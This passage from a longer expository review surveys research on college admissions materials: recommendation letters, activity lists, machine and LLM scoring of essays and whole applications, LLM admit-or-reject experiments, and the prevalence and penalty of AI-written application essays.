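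Rothstein then counted features of 17,645 letters, such as length, topics and common words, and trained a model to predict from these alone whether the reader with the letters would give the higher score. Rothstein used this prediction as a measure of letter strength, which was higher for longer letters and those with more academic vocabulary. The measure had some predictive power, but on new files it explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether the score was higher. Most of that variation came from things these features missed or from differences between the readers.

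Berkeley's category of underrepresented applicants is broader than the Common App's. It includes low-income and first-generation applicants and those from low-scoring high schools, so "disadvantaged" describes it better. Disadvantaged applicants had weaker letters on average, with a predicted 27.8% chance of a higher score against 30.3% for other applicants. Yet readers put less weight on letter strength when the applicant was disadvantaged, and including letters slightly helped the average disadvantaged applicant. Rothstein suggests that letters revealed hardship as well as strength, and that readers rewarded both.

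Letters added little information about which applicants were disadvantaged once the rest of the file was available. The quantifiable parts of the application explained 39.5% of the variation in who was disadvantaged, and adding the letters raised that to 40.5%. The Alvero studies did not run this check on essays, so they don't show how much essays add about income beyond what a college can already infer from the rest of the file.

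Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2023), in *Varying Impacts of Letters of Recommendation on College Admissions*, estimated how letters affect the chance of admission. They compared 11,143 applicants who sent letters with others who didn't, weighted to match them on grades, test scores, school characteristics and the first reader's verdict. They estimated that letters raised the chance of admission by about five percentage points, from 17%. Some benefit was almost guaranteed, because the university had told readers that letters could only help. The true effect may also be smaller, because applicants who arrange letters may be more conscientious in ways not recorded in the data.

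Applicants with less than a 5% predicted chance of admission gained almost nothing from letters, and those closer to the borderline gained much more. The estimated gain was 4.5 points for disadvantaged applicants and 6.2 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the middle range of predicted chances, disadvantaged applicants seemed to gain more than others, but fewer of them were in the higher ranges, where letters helped most. When Ben-Michael and colleagues simulated a rule requiring letters from everyone, the share of disadvantaged students in the admitted class barely changed.

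### Activities

The activities list looks much more like data. For each activity, the Common App records the type, the hours and weeks spent on it, the years of involvement, any position or honour in up to 50 characters, and a description in up to 150.

In *Inequality beyond Standardized Tests*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) coded about six million of these entries from 873,615 applicants, each of whom had applied to at least one college that admits 40% or fewer of its applicants. They listed words that signal top-level leadership, such as "captain" and "founder", and words that signal distinction, such as "prize" and "1st place". After reading samples, they added exceptions so that "interned for the CEO" would not count as leadership. To check the program against human judgment, three graduate assistants rated 320 descriptions for each category. With the program included as another rater,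 the intraclass correlation was 0.68 for leadership and 0.47 for distinction, about as high as among the people alone. People agree only moderately on what counts as a distinction, even when they have just 150 characters to read.

White applicants listed an average of 7.4 activities and Black applicants 4.8. Applicants with a parent who had finished a four-year degree listed 42% more activities than first-generation applicants. White applicants also reported 68% more top leadership roles than Black applicants, but these roles made up about the same share of each group's listed activities, 13–15% across races and income levels. A college that counts leadership roles will therefore favour groups with more opportunities to join activities, while one that uses the share will find almost no gap. Both measures use the same entries, and a college can't tell from the data which is the better measure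 of leadership.

Differences between schools explain only part of the gap in the number of activities listed. Among students at the same school with test scores in the top 5%, first-generation applicants still listed 0.69 fewer activities. They may leave some of what they do off the form. The Common App accepts family responsibilities as an activity, but Park and colleagues think students may need more explicit prompting to list them.

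About a third of applicants filled all ten activity slots, and private consultants coach families on how to describe the activities. Lafayette College in Pennsylvania decided in 2023 to consider only six. Applicants there no longer benefit from listing more, but they can still polish their descriptions of those six.

### Grades and courses

Even grades need interpretation before they can be compared. In the same sample, more than a third of applicants reported an average above the top of their school's scale, because many schools give extra points for advanced courses. Only 17% reported an average below 90% of the scale's top, roughly an A minus. A few typed 400 when they meant 4.00. Because so many averages fall within a narrow range, a small difference between two of them may come from the schools' weighting rules.

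Grades and courses are the easiest parts of a file to put into context with numbers. Berkeley gives its readers figures to set beside the grades, including the average SAT score and parental income at the applicant's school, the school's rank on state tests, and the courses the applicant took relative to those the school offered. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used each applicant's rank by grades within the school. These figures don't show why a student has a particular record. A student who took two of the ten advanced courses on offer may have avoided hard work, had a timetable clash or had a job after school. A reader can find out only if someone mentions the reason in an essay or a letter.

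### Two applicants with the same codes

Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, each list three activities. For each activity, a program records the type, the time spent, and whether the entry mentions top-level leadership or a distinction.

| What the program records for both | What Ana's file contains | What Ben's file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work, 15 hours a week for 40 weeks a year, no leadership, no distinction | She closes a supermarket at night, and her counsellor writes that her wages help pay the rent | He answers phones at his uncle's law firm |
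| Debate, 4 hours a week for 30 weeks, leadership | She founded the club and ran it without a coach | His teammates elected him captain of a team with a paid coach |
| Community service, 5 hours a week for 30 weeks, leadership and distinction | She founded a homework club in her building, which won a town prize | He founded a charity with a consultant's help, which won a town prize |

Each applicant is coded as having three activities, two leadership roles, one distinction and 870 hours a year, so a model that uses only these codes must score them equally. Many readers would prefer Ana. The codes leave out why she took the job, what help she had, and how much of each achievement was her own. Readers learn these things by reading the list alongside the counsellor's letter and the school's profile.

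A better program could recover some of this information. Adding the share of low-income pupils at each school would probably separate the two applicants, but it would also favor a wealthy classmate of Ana's. A large language model given the whole file could connect the rent with the supermarket job, but it would still need a rule for how much that connection should count, and readers do not agree on one. A reader might prefer Ben, for example, if his charity raised $50,000 and the college wants students who can organize on that scale. His value to the college would also depend on whom else it admits.

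Ana's advantage also depends on her counsellor knowing about the rent. A counsellor with 385 students might not have known, and unless Ana mentioned it herself, a human reader would then miss it too.

### Whether the unmeasured part is noise or privilege

A sceptic can reply that what the codes leave out is mostly noise or privilege, so dropping it would make admissions fairer. The noise and privilege claims are separate, because noise shows up as disagreement between readers, while privilege shows up as agreement that tracks applicants' advantages.

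There is plenty of evidence that readers' ratings are noisy. Berkeley's readers often disagreed about the same file, and in the Dutch study, ratings of personal statements barely predicted grades.

The evidence on privilege is harder to interpret. In Rothstein's data, the gap in letter strength between disadvantaged applicants and others shrank by about half after adjusting for the rest of the application. It almost disappeared after also adjusting for how much each application, letters included, resembled those of disadvantaged applicants. Readers therefore tended to reward the kind of letter that advantaged applicants get, but Rothstein could not tell whether those letters deserved it. Kim and colleagues note that in Chetty, Deming and Friedman's study, applicants from the richest 1% also got the strongest letter ratings more often than others with comparable test scores. They also cite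 a study which found that highly selective colleges that give more weight to essays, letters and interviews enrol fewer students with Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students. The study found no such relationship for underrepresented minority students.

The file would still reflect privilege without the essays and letters. SAT scores explained almost as much of the variation in family income as essay style did. A coded list of activities favours applicants who could afford more of them and, as in Ana's file, can also hide disadvantage.

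Some evidence suggests that essays contain information about academic ability. *The topography of thought* measured how much ground students' application essays covered and how quickly they moved from point to point. Students whose essays covered more ground, and moved more slowly, later earned higher grades. This also held in engineering, natural sciences, nursing and geology, where grades depend less on essay writing, although the result for pace in those fields fell just short of statistical significance. The effects are small, and because a program measured the text, they support the value of essays more than the value of human readers' impressions of them.

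Neither study of the Berkeley letters followed students after admission, so neither offers a comparable finding. On this evidence, there is a good case against trusting one reader's impression but a weaker case for discarding the material. According to the California Policy Lab's *Letters of Recommendation at UC Berkeley*, Berkeley now asks for letters only from applicants on the cusp of admission, which spares teachers and counsellors from writing letters that would almost never change a decision.

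## Machines that score essays and whole files

Developers build essay-scoring programs in two ways. They can train a text model on essays that people have already scored, or give a large language model a rubric to apply. Some researchers have also asked language models to judge whole applications. The usual test of these programs is how closely their scores match those of human readers, who often disagree with each other.

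### Training a model on scored essays

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace trained essay scoring to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted a marker's score from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Testing organizations later built systems that used many more features of grammar and vocabulary. These matched human markers well on the kinds of essay they had learned from, but often did worse on other kinds. Newer systems start from a model that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text.

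Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, applied this newer approach to 309,594 Common App applications from 2008–09. Each included an essay of up to 150 words about one activity or job. Two researchers read batches of these essays and chose seven personal qualities to look for: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation (enjoying the activity for its own sake) and goal pursuit.

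People then marked each quality as present or absent in 3,131 of the essays. Five research assistants did this after training until they agreed closely with one of the researchers, and pairs of them coded 206 essays independently as a check. Separately, 36 admissions officers coded the same 3,131 essays after a short introduction with definitions and an example. Lira and colleagues report that two officers rated every essay. (They also report an average of 86 essays per officer, which would be enough for only one.)

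The model was RoBERTa, which had learned English by guessing hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. The researchers first continued this training on application essays that nobody had coded, so that the model adapted to how applicants write. They then fine-tuned it separately for each quality, adjusting its final layers to predict the human codes, once with the assistants' codes and once with the officers'. They ran the fine-tuned models on the remaining 306,463 essays.

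For each quality, the model outputs a likelihood between 0 and 1. Benjamin Lira told Inside Higher Ed that a sentence about donating clothing to a homeless shelter gets 99.8% for prosocial purpose, while "I like cheese" gets less than 1%.

The table reports agreement between people as Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. It reports the model's agreement with people as a correlation, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

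| Quality | Between assistants (alpha) | Model and assistants (correlation) | Between officers (alpha) | Model and officers (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Perseverance | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Teamwork | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
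| Goal pursuit | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The model did best on the qualities that people coded most consistently. It also distinguished between the qualities, since its score for one had almost no correlation with human codes for another. The officers had only to decide whether 150 words showed a plan or a goal, yet they agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict.

Where more than one person had coded an essay, the model's scores correlated with the officers' codes at 0.60 on average, while two officers' codes correlated with each other at only 0.28. A model can agree with a reader more closely than a second reader does because it learns from many readers' codes, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. That probably explains only part of the gap. If two officers' codes correlate at 0.28, even a perfect scorer should correlate with one officer's codes at only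 about 0.53, the square root of 0.28. The 0.60 presumably comes from comparing the model with both officers' codes combined, which are more reliable than one person's. The assistants' figures, 0.74 for the model and 0.69 for a second person, are closer together and easier to believe.

### Group differences and graduation

The machine scores differed little between demographic groups. Across the 306,463 essays, the average gap was about 0.05 standard deviations, against 0.38 for test scores and 0.17 for participation in activities. The main exception was prosocial purpose, on which women in the coded sample scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men. Human coders also rated women higher on it. The model was about equally accurate for different groups. Its average correlation with the assistants' codes was 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men. Accuracy differed significantly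 in about one in ten comparisons between groups, and in half of those the model was more accurate for the disadvantaged group.

These results seem to conflict with Alvero and colleagues' finding that essays carry a good deal of information about family income. Lira and colleagues suggest that personal qualities are spread more evenly across groups than topics and vocabulary are, though they add that the essays they studied were much shorter. The results may also differ because a yes-or-no code for teamwork discards most of what an essay contains, including much of what reveals the writer's background.

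The same coarseness limits what a college can learn from the scores. An essay counted as showing leadership if the applicant had held a leadership role or only discussed why leadership matters. Ana, who ran a debate club without a coach, and Ben, who captained a team with a paid coach, could both score near the maximum.

Lira and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted graduation within six years, which 78% of the students achieved. With only the seven scores, the AUC was 0.560 for the assistant-trained models and 0.576 for the officer-trained ones, only slightly better than guessing. The officers' own codes did no better. In the coded sample, their AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.603 for the model's scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

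Most of the seven scores still predicted graduation after the researchers adjusted for test scores, activities and background, but only weakly. The strongest was prosocial purpose. For a student with a 78% chance of graduating, a prosocial purpose score one standard deviation higher on the officer-trained model corresponds to a chance of about 80%. Test scores one standard deviation higher correspond to about 84%.

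A model that the researchers trained directly on graduation, without the seven qualities, predicted it better from the same essays, with an AUC of 0.626. A college would find this model harder to defend, because nobody chose which features of an essay raise its score. Students whose parents had degrees were more likely to graduate, so a model like this could score applicants higher for signs that their parents had degrees. The seven-quality version is somewhat less accurate, but it produces scores that an admissions office can name and check.

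The study is also limited by the age and length of its essays. They were written in 2008–09, before applicants could ask a chatbot for help, and AI-written essays are now widespread, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). The study's essays were also a quarter as long as today's main Common App essay, which allows 650 words. DiMasi, in *Using AI to Quantify Personal Qualities from College Applications*, a University of Pennsylvania student project, tried the same kind of model on 1,724 full-length essays. On the 100 essays that two people had also coded, the average correlation with the human codes was 0.60, and the scores again had little relationship with demographics, grades or test scores. The applicants were not typical, because they had all taken courses with the National Education Equity Lab, a non-profit that brings college courses to poorer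 high schools. DiMasi had no data on how they did later.

Lira and colleagues recommend using such scores to support human judgment, not to replace it. One of their reasons is that a model misses absurd exceptions. Theirs rated "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" as strongly prosocial, an error a human reader would catch. They also expect richer applicants to be better able to tailor their essays to the scoring.

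### Giving a language model a rubric

The other method needs no training. Someone writes a prompt containing the task, the rubric, the essay, and sometimes a few scored examples, and the LLM replies with a score. Such a scorer is quick to build but also easy to alter by accident, since rewording the prompt or switching to a new version of the model can shift the scores.

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, published between January 2022 and August 2025, that compared LLM scores with human ones. The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Its penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the gap, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. Unlike a correlation, QWK penalizes a scorer that puts the essays in the right order but marks them all too low.

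Across 65 studies, agreement between automated and human scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many results fell short of 0.70, a common benchmark for using automated scores alongside human ones. Agreement varied almost as much within some studies, and in one it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. Agreement tended to be higher with better models, detailed rubrics and worked examples. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, and 55 concerned language-learning tasks, so they offer little evidence of how a current model would score a personal essay.

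A trial at Purdue University comes closer to admissions. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) describe how their office used an LLM to score applications to an undergraduate summer research programme. The programme received about 3,000 applications for 2026. Eligibility rules, such as a minimum grade average of 3.2 and a statement of at least 450 words, cut these to about 1,200. In earlier years the office had recruited and trained a team of people to score the statements of purpose, which took weeks.

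The rubric gave 0 to 3 points each for motivation for research, initiative, understanding of the programme, fit with career plans, reflection on experience, and problem solving. An earlier version, written for people, used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm". The staff found that the model scored statements much better when each level described something a reader could observe, such as whether the applicant had applied for opportunities through a competitive process. For every score, the model had to give arguments for and against the applicant and quote short excerpts from the statement as evidence.

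The programme coordinator scored about three statements at each level (high, medium and low) and put them in the prompt as examples. The staff then adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. This is a weak check, because the staff had tuned the prompt on those same statements. They did not compare the model with human scorers on new statements, and they name a proper comparison and a fairness audit as future work.

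The staff tried three OpenAI models on the full set. GPT-5.2 followed the rubric most closely, GPT-4o was lenient or erratic with weak statements, and GPT-5-mini's analysis was too shallow to use. The gap between the three models' highest and lowest scores averaged about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored 13 or more out of 18, and four points or more for those it scored below 10. Aggarwal and colleagues think weak statements leave more room for interpretation. However, some of the gap must come from GPT-4o's leniency and GPT-5-mini's poor analysis, so it does not show how reliable GPT-5.2 is on its own.

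Disagreement about the weakest applicants matters less than disagreement near the cut-off when a programme picks only the strongest. Disagreement about the weakest would matter more to a college that used low scores to decide which files to leave unread.

GPT-5.2 scored all 1,200 statements overnight for $25. The coordinator then went through the applicants in order of total score, checked the quoted evidence and flagged the promising ones. This took about four hours, an average of 12 seconds per applicant, compared with about 12 minutes per file for UNC's readers. Twelve seconds is enough to check a quotation but not to read a statement of 500 to 2,000 words. The coordinator made every choice, but the model's scores and excerpts probably shaped most of them. If the model overlooked something good in a low-scoring statement, the coordinator had little chance of finding it.

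### Asking a language model to admit or reject

LLMs can also make admissions decisions directly. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested how four small open models treat applicants from richer and poorer families. The models were Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Real applications are confidential, so the researchers invented 30,000 applicants. They gave each one a family income and used published statistics to generate the rest of the profile from it. Richer applicants tended to have higher SAT scores (a correlation of about 0.4 with income), slightly better grades and more activities, and were more likely to attend a private school. Poorer ones were more likely to be first-generation students and to qualify for an application fee waiver. The profiles also included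 a postcode, leadership roles and awards, but no essays or letters.

Nghiem and colleagues prompted the model to act as a member of the admissions committee at one of 60 real colleges, 20 in each of three bands of selectivity. In one version of the prompt, the model had to answer only "admit" or "reject", and in the other it had to write an explanation of up to five sentences first. They then estimated how much each part of the profile changed the odds of admission, holding the others constant.

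When the models gave one-word answers, all of them favoured applicants with signs of hardship except Llama, whose preference could not be estimated because it rejected nearly everyone. The table shows how many times higher the odds of admission were for an applicant with each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Answer format | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation student | Decision only | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 |
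| | Explanation first | 1.38 | 3.54 | 7.22 |
| Fee waiver | Decision only | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| | Explanation first | 3.67 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| One-fifth higher in academic and activity record | Decision only | 2.73 | 2.94 | 2.45 |
| | Explanation first | 2.74 | 1.58 | 2.08 |

Nghiem and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but their estimates are more mixed. When the models had to explain their decisions, the advantage for first-generation students shrank in all three, while the advantage for a fee waiver grew in two and shrank in one. Measured in odds, the effect of a stronger record fell by almost half for Mistral and hardly changed for Gemma. The individual reversals fit the abstract better. With explanations, the models more often changed a rejection to an admission for poorer applicants and, except for Gemma, more often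 changed an admission to a rejection for richer ones.

Llama changed most, going from rejecting almost everyone to admitting applicants at rates that suited each band of colleges. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Gemma's admission rate in the least selective band fell from 74% to 33% when the prompt gave a college's exact acceptance rate instead of a range.

The explanations mentioned first-generation status 67% of the time and fee waivers 44%, but postcodes only 5%. The models thus responded mainly to explicit labels. When the signs of wealth were indirect, the preference reversed slightly, and applicants from richer postcodes or private schools had marginally better odds. An applicant can face hardship that no label on the form records, and a good human reader would look for signs of it elsewhere.

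Some of the models' explanations would alarm an admissions dean. One invented applicant to Amherst College had a 3.73 grade average and an SAT score of 1139, had attended a private school and had no fee waiver. Qwen admitted the applicant. Llama recommended rejection, writing that the background might show "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values". Nghiem and colleagues warn that such an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

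The study shows what the models prefer but cannot test whether they choose well, because nobody had made admissions decisions on these applicants to compare against. All four models were small ones from 2024, far weaker than those available in late 2026, and Nghiem and colleagues expect models of other sizes to behave differently. Still, a college that asks an LLM for decisions also gets preferences it did not choose, and these can change when the college edits the prompt.

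### Two attempts to quantify the whole file

*Quantifying Holistic Review* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) proposes a single score that combines an applicant's academic record, essays and activities. GPT-4o rates the content, language and structure of each essay from 1 to 5 and scores each activity for impact. The formula weights the three parts partly by statistical fit and partly by expert judgment.

In the main results, the essay module explained 80% of the variation in essay quality, and the combined scores placed 75% of applicants in the correct admission tier. But the applicants were invented, and there were only 200 essays. The good essays were examples that top universities had published as successful, the average ones were AI-generated, and the poor ones were badly organized or off-topic essays that the researchers had generated or picked. A model could do well on this set by distinguishing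 published essays from machine-written ones, which is a different skill from judging real applicants' essays, most of which fall between those extremes.

The tier result has a similar weakness. The model correctly classified every applicant in the top three tiers but none in the lowest, which had very few examples. Zeng and Shen list weights of 0.40 for academics, 0.31 for essays and 0.29 for activities, but the formula gives 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25.

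Zeng and Shen fairly call their results a proof of concept, because they connect the parts into a working program but don't show that it agrees with any admissions office. An American college could not lawfully use the program as it stands, because it adds as many as 12 points out of 100 for characteristics that include belonging to an underrepresented minority. The Supreme Court rejected a fixed bonus of that kind in *Gratz*.

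*LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction* (Abbadi, Himeur et al., 2025) tested whether an LLM's score would improve a model that predicts admission. The study merged four datasets with about 2,350 records, of which 1,650 came from two sets of school marks rather than college applications. None of the datasets included personal statements, so the researchers generated statements from each student's grades and other data, and asked GPT-4 how likely the student was to get in.

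The score added almost nothing to accuracy, which was predictable because a statement written from the data can't contain information that the data lack. The experiment shows that the software runs, but it isn't evidence for or against the value of real essays.

Abbadi and colleagues also deleted 39 of the 400 records in their graduate admissions data before the final test, because the outcome seemed not to fit the applicant's record. Some applicants with excellent scores had been rejected, and others with weaker scores had received offers. Their best model's accuracy then rose from 86.5% to 91.0%. But holistic review produces such cases, so removing them makes admissions look more like a formula than it is.

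### What agreement with human scores proves

High agreement shows that a program can reproduce the judgments of a particular group of readers on a particular kind of text, but the match may not hold for other readers or other kinds of text. Still, a program that matches the average of several readers is more useful than one tired reader, and Virginia Tech already uses a machine score alongside a human one for its application essays.

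Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested this directly, though on coursework rather than admissions essays. Three models current in March 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities without seeing any marked examples. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best for each model and tested it on the rest. The best QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, so testing only at Cambridge would have greatly overestimated agreement at the other two.

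No prompt was best for every model or every university. Adding the full marking rubric helped none of the models and made Gemini's marks clearly worse. This seems to conflict with Purdue's experience and with the pattern Li and colleagues saw across studies. One difference is that Purdue's staff rewrote their rubric around observable behaviour, while Corsi and colleagues used the universities' existing rubrics.

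An overall agreement figure also doesn't show where the errors fall. All three models squeezed their marks towards the middle. Assignments that people had marked below 50 got almost 12 points too many, and those with first-class marks of 70 or more got about 12 too few. On average, a 10-point gap between two assignments shrank to about three. Some shrinkage is inevitable, since very high and very low human marks are partly luck. Earlier research on how well British markers agree suggests that even a perfect marker would shrink a 10-point gap to roughly 5 to 9.

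Squeezing scores into a narrower range does no harm if an office uses them only to put essays in order. It matters if the office sets a cut-off or adds the essay score to other scores, because the essays will then count for less than the office intended. A selective college would be choosing mostly among the strong applicants whose scores the models pushed down.

Asking several models and trusting them when they agree does not help much either. The three models' marks were all too high or all too low on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent, and averaging them did no better than using the best one. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. But each assignment had only one final human mark, so in some of these cases the models may have been right and the marker wrong.

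Two scorers can also reach similar marks for different reasons. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the writing, such as sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. Human marks were reliably related to five of them, while the average marks of three models were reliably related to 20. Averaging reduces noise, which makes such links easier to detect, and the pattern did not hold at Nottingham. Alvero and colleagues found that style is related to family income, so if the pattern carries over to admissions essays, a program could agree with readers on average and still reward the polish that richer applicants can more easily acquire.

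Consistency is separate from agreement. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times, the marks were nearly identical. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), five older models scored 67 Italian university essays three times each, and their rankings changed considerably between rounds. Newer models may be steadier, but the studies also differed in language, task and prompt, so an admissions office would need to test consistency on its own files.

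A program's agreement with human readers doesn't show that the readers are right. If a program had copied the Dutch raters of personal statements perfectly, its scores would have had the same 0.09 correlation with first-year grades as theirs. In Lira and colleagues' study, the officers' codes were much less consistent than the research assistants', and the models trained on the officers' codes matched people less well, yet those models' scores predicted graduation slightly better. To find out whether a score is worth using, a college has to follow the students it admits and compare their scores with how they do.

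## Essays written with AI and what readers can still learn from them

An essay score from a reader or a program helps a college only if the essay reflects the applicant. Applicants have long had help from parents, teachers and, if they could afford them, consultants. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost anyone has been able to get help from a program that can write the whole essay.

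### How many applicants use AI

The evidence covering the longest period comes from a competitive US master's programme in public policy. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, analyses 7,462 applications submitted to the programme between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote five or more essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited writing help. From 2023 the statement also prohibited the use of generative AI.

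The researchers ran every essay through GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for stylistic patterns typical of machine text and labels a document "AI written", "mixed" or "human". In their main analysis they counted only essays labelled "AI written" with high confidence. They also tried looser definitions of AI use and a second detector, Pangram. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

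| Year | GPTZero, "AI written", high confidence | GPTZero, "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence | Pangram, "AI written" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 65.9% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 75.6% | 45.9% |

The first three rows measure false alarms, because the 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT came out. The strict definition produces few false alarms, but it misses applicants who used AI for only part of an essay, and the programme banned partial use too. The true figure for 2025 is therefore probably above 56%. International applicants used AI far more than domestic ones that year (69.3% against 38.6%), and younger applicants more than older ones. Test scores and undergraduate major made little difference.

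Other schools show less use, at least in the first full cycle after ChatGPT. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran GPTZero on 6,000 essays sent to one US medical school, half from 2021–22 and half from 2023–24. The share of personal statements rated more likely than not to involve AI rose from 2.7% to 12.3%. The 2.7% is mostly false alarms, so the real rise is about ten percentage points. The school's own extra essays showed more signs of AI than the personal statement, which applicants send to every medical school.

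In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 undergraduate applications to a selective US engineering school from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They had GPT-4o write essays on the Common App questions, then scored each applicant's essay from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording resembled those essays rather than ones written before ChatGPT. The average score stayed around 0.03 to 0.05 until 2023, then jumped to between 0.08 and 0.10. These scores are useful for comparing groups, but they can't prove that a particular applicant used AI.

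### What AI does to an essay

To find out whether essays had improved, Isley and colleagues had an LLM, GPT-5-mini, grade roughly 37,000 of them from 1 to 5 on grammar, style, clarity, response to the question, voice, commitment to public service, and leadership. Where possible, the instructions tied grades to something countable. For example, an essay with at most one surface error got 5 for grammar, and one with 11 or more got 1. Five of the programme's admissions officers each rated up to 100 real essays on a six-point scale, and the researchers combined the seven grades into one quality score using the weights that best reproduced the officers' ratings. Response to the question had the largest weight, and the weights for clarity and leadership were too small to distinguish from zero.

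The weighted score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average rating. That is good agreement for essays, but it is probably inflated because the researchers fitted the weights to the same essays they used to measure it. An LLM might also overrate prose by other LLMs, though a further analysis gives some evidence against this. The officers gave about the same ratings to AI-written and human-written essays that had the same machine score and looked equally suspicious to them.

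Essay quality rose sharply after 2022, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025 the gains in these areas were about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Content improved less, and it had begun improving on some points, including leadership and response to the question, before ChatGPT.

Lee and colleagues found that essays had also grown more alike. In 2020, admitted applicants used slightly more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than rejected ones. By 2024, that difference had largely disappeared, as had most of the stylistic difference between applicants who received a fee waiver (the study's marker of low income) and those who did not. The convergence began before ChatGPT's release and sped up afterwards.

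Essays written entirely by an LLM tend to resemble those of privileged applicants. For *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), researchers trained models on real admissions essays to predict the writer's background, then ran them on essays by several LLMs. Depending on the LLM, the models attributed 74% to 90% of the essays to applicants with college-educated parents and 60% to 95% to applicants from private schools, although 85% of the real applicants had gone to public schools. However, most of the LLMs also wrote more like applicants with below-median grades.

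Describing the applicant to the LLM does little to make its essays more like applicants' own. The same paper cites an experiment in which some prompts included details such as race, gender and parents' education. Essays written with and without these details resembled each other more than they resembled applicants' essays. An applicant who gives a chatbot a rough draft and some real memories would presumably get a more personal essay.

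Clean grammar and orderly paragraphs are now weak evidence of how well an applicant writes alone, whether a person or a program scores the essay. Scoring consistently doesn't solve this problem. If a model had learned from old essays the link Alvero and colleagues found between commas and SAT scores, it would credit applicants for commas that a chatbot added. Lira and colleagues' model would score a sentence about volunteering as highly prosocial even if a chatbot wrote it. The content of essays may still be informative, since AI changed it less. How much useful information a college has lost also depends on what it wanted from the essay. Isley and colleagues point out that writing with AI is becoming standard professional practice, so a college may care less about unaided prose than it used to.

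### Whether AI use costs applicants a place

Better essays did not bring AI users more offers. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles of the public policy programme, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap came from other differences between applicants who used AI and those who did not. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 other facts about each applicant, including grades, work history and the strength of the recommendation letters, the gap fell to 1.5 points per essay. AI users submitted 2.32 flagged essays on average, so their total adjusted gap was about 3.5 points.

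When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, to compare essays that were equally good, the gap grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 for the typical user. This adjustment can distort the estimated penalty for AI use, because using AI itself raises essay quality. Adjusting for something that the cause under study has already changed can lead to this problem, called post-treatment bias. If two applicants' essays get the same score and only one applicant used a chatbot, the other is probably the stronger writer, and perhaps stronger in ways the data don't include. If officers prefer that applicant for those strengths, the adjusted gap still includes their preference as part of the penalty for AI.

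The 1.5 figure avoids this problem because it estimates the overall effect of AI use on an applicant's chances, combining the benefit of polish with the harm from suspicion. It could still be too high if AI users were weaker in ways that even 400 facts don't capture.

The admissions office did not run essays through a detector, so a penalty would have to come from the readers' own suspicions. To test how accurate those suspicions were, the researchers asked the same five officers to rate how likely it was that an AI had written each of the 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had flagged. The officers' AUC for telling the flagged essays from the rest was 0.70. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

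About 68% of the ratings that leaned towards AI were of essays that GPTZero had flagged. But the sample was an even mix of flagged and unflagged essays, whereas GPTZero flagged about 22% of application essays in 2024. If the officers had judged that year's essays equally well, only about 37% of those they suspected would have been flagged, though some of the rest would have been partly machine-written.

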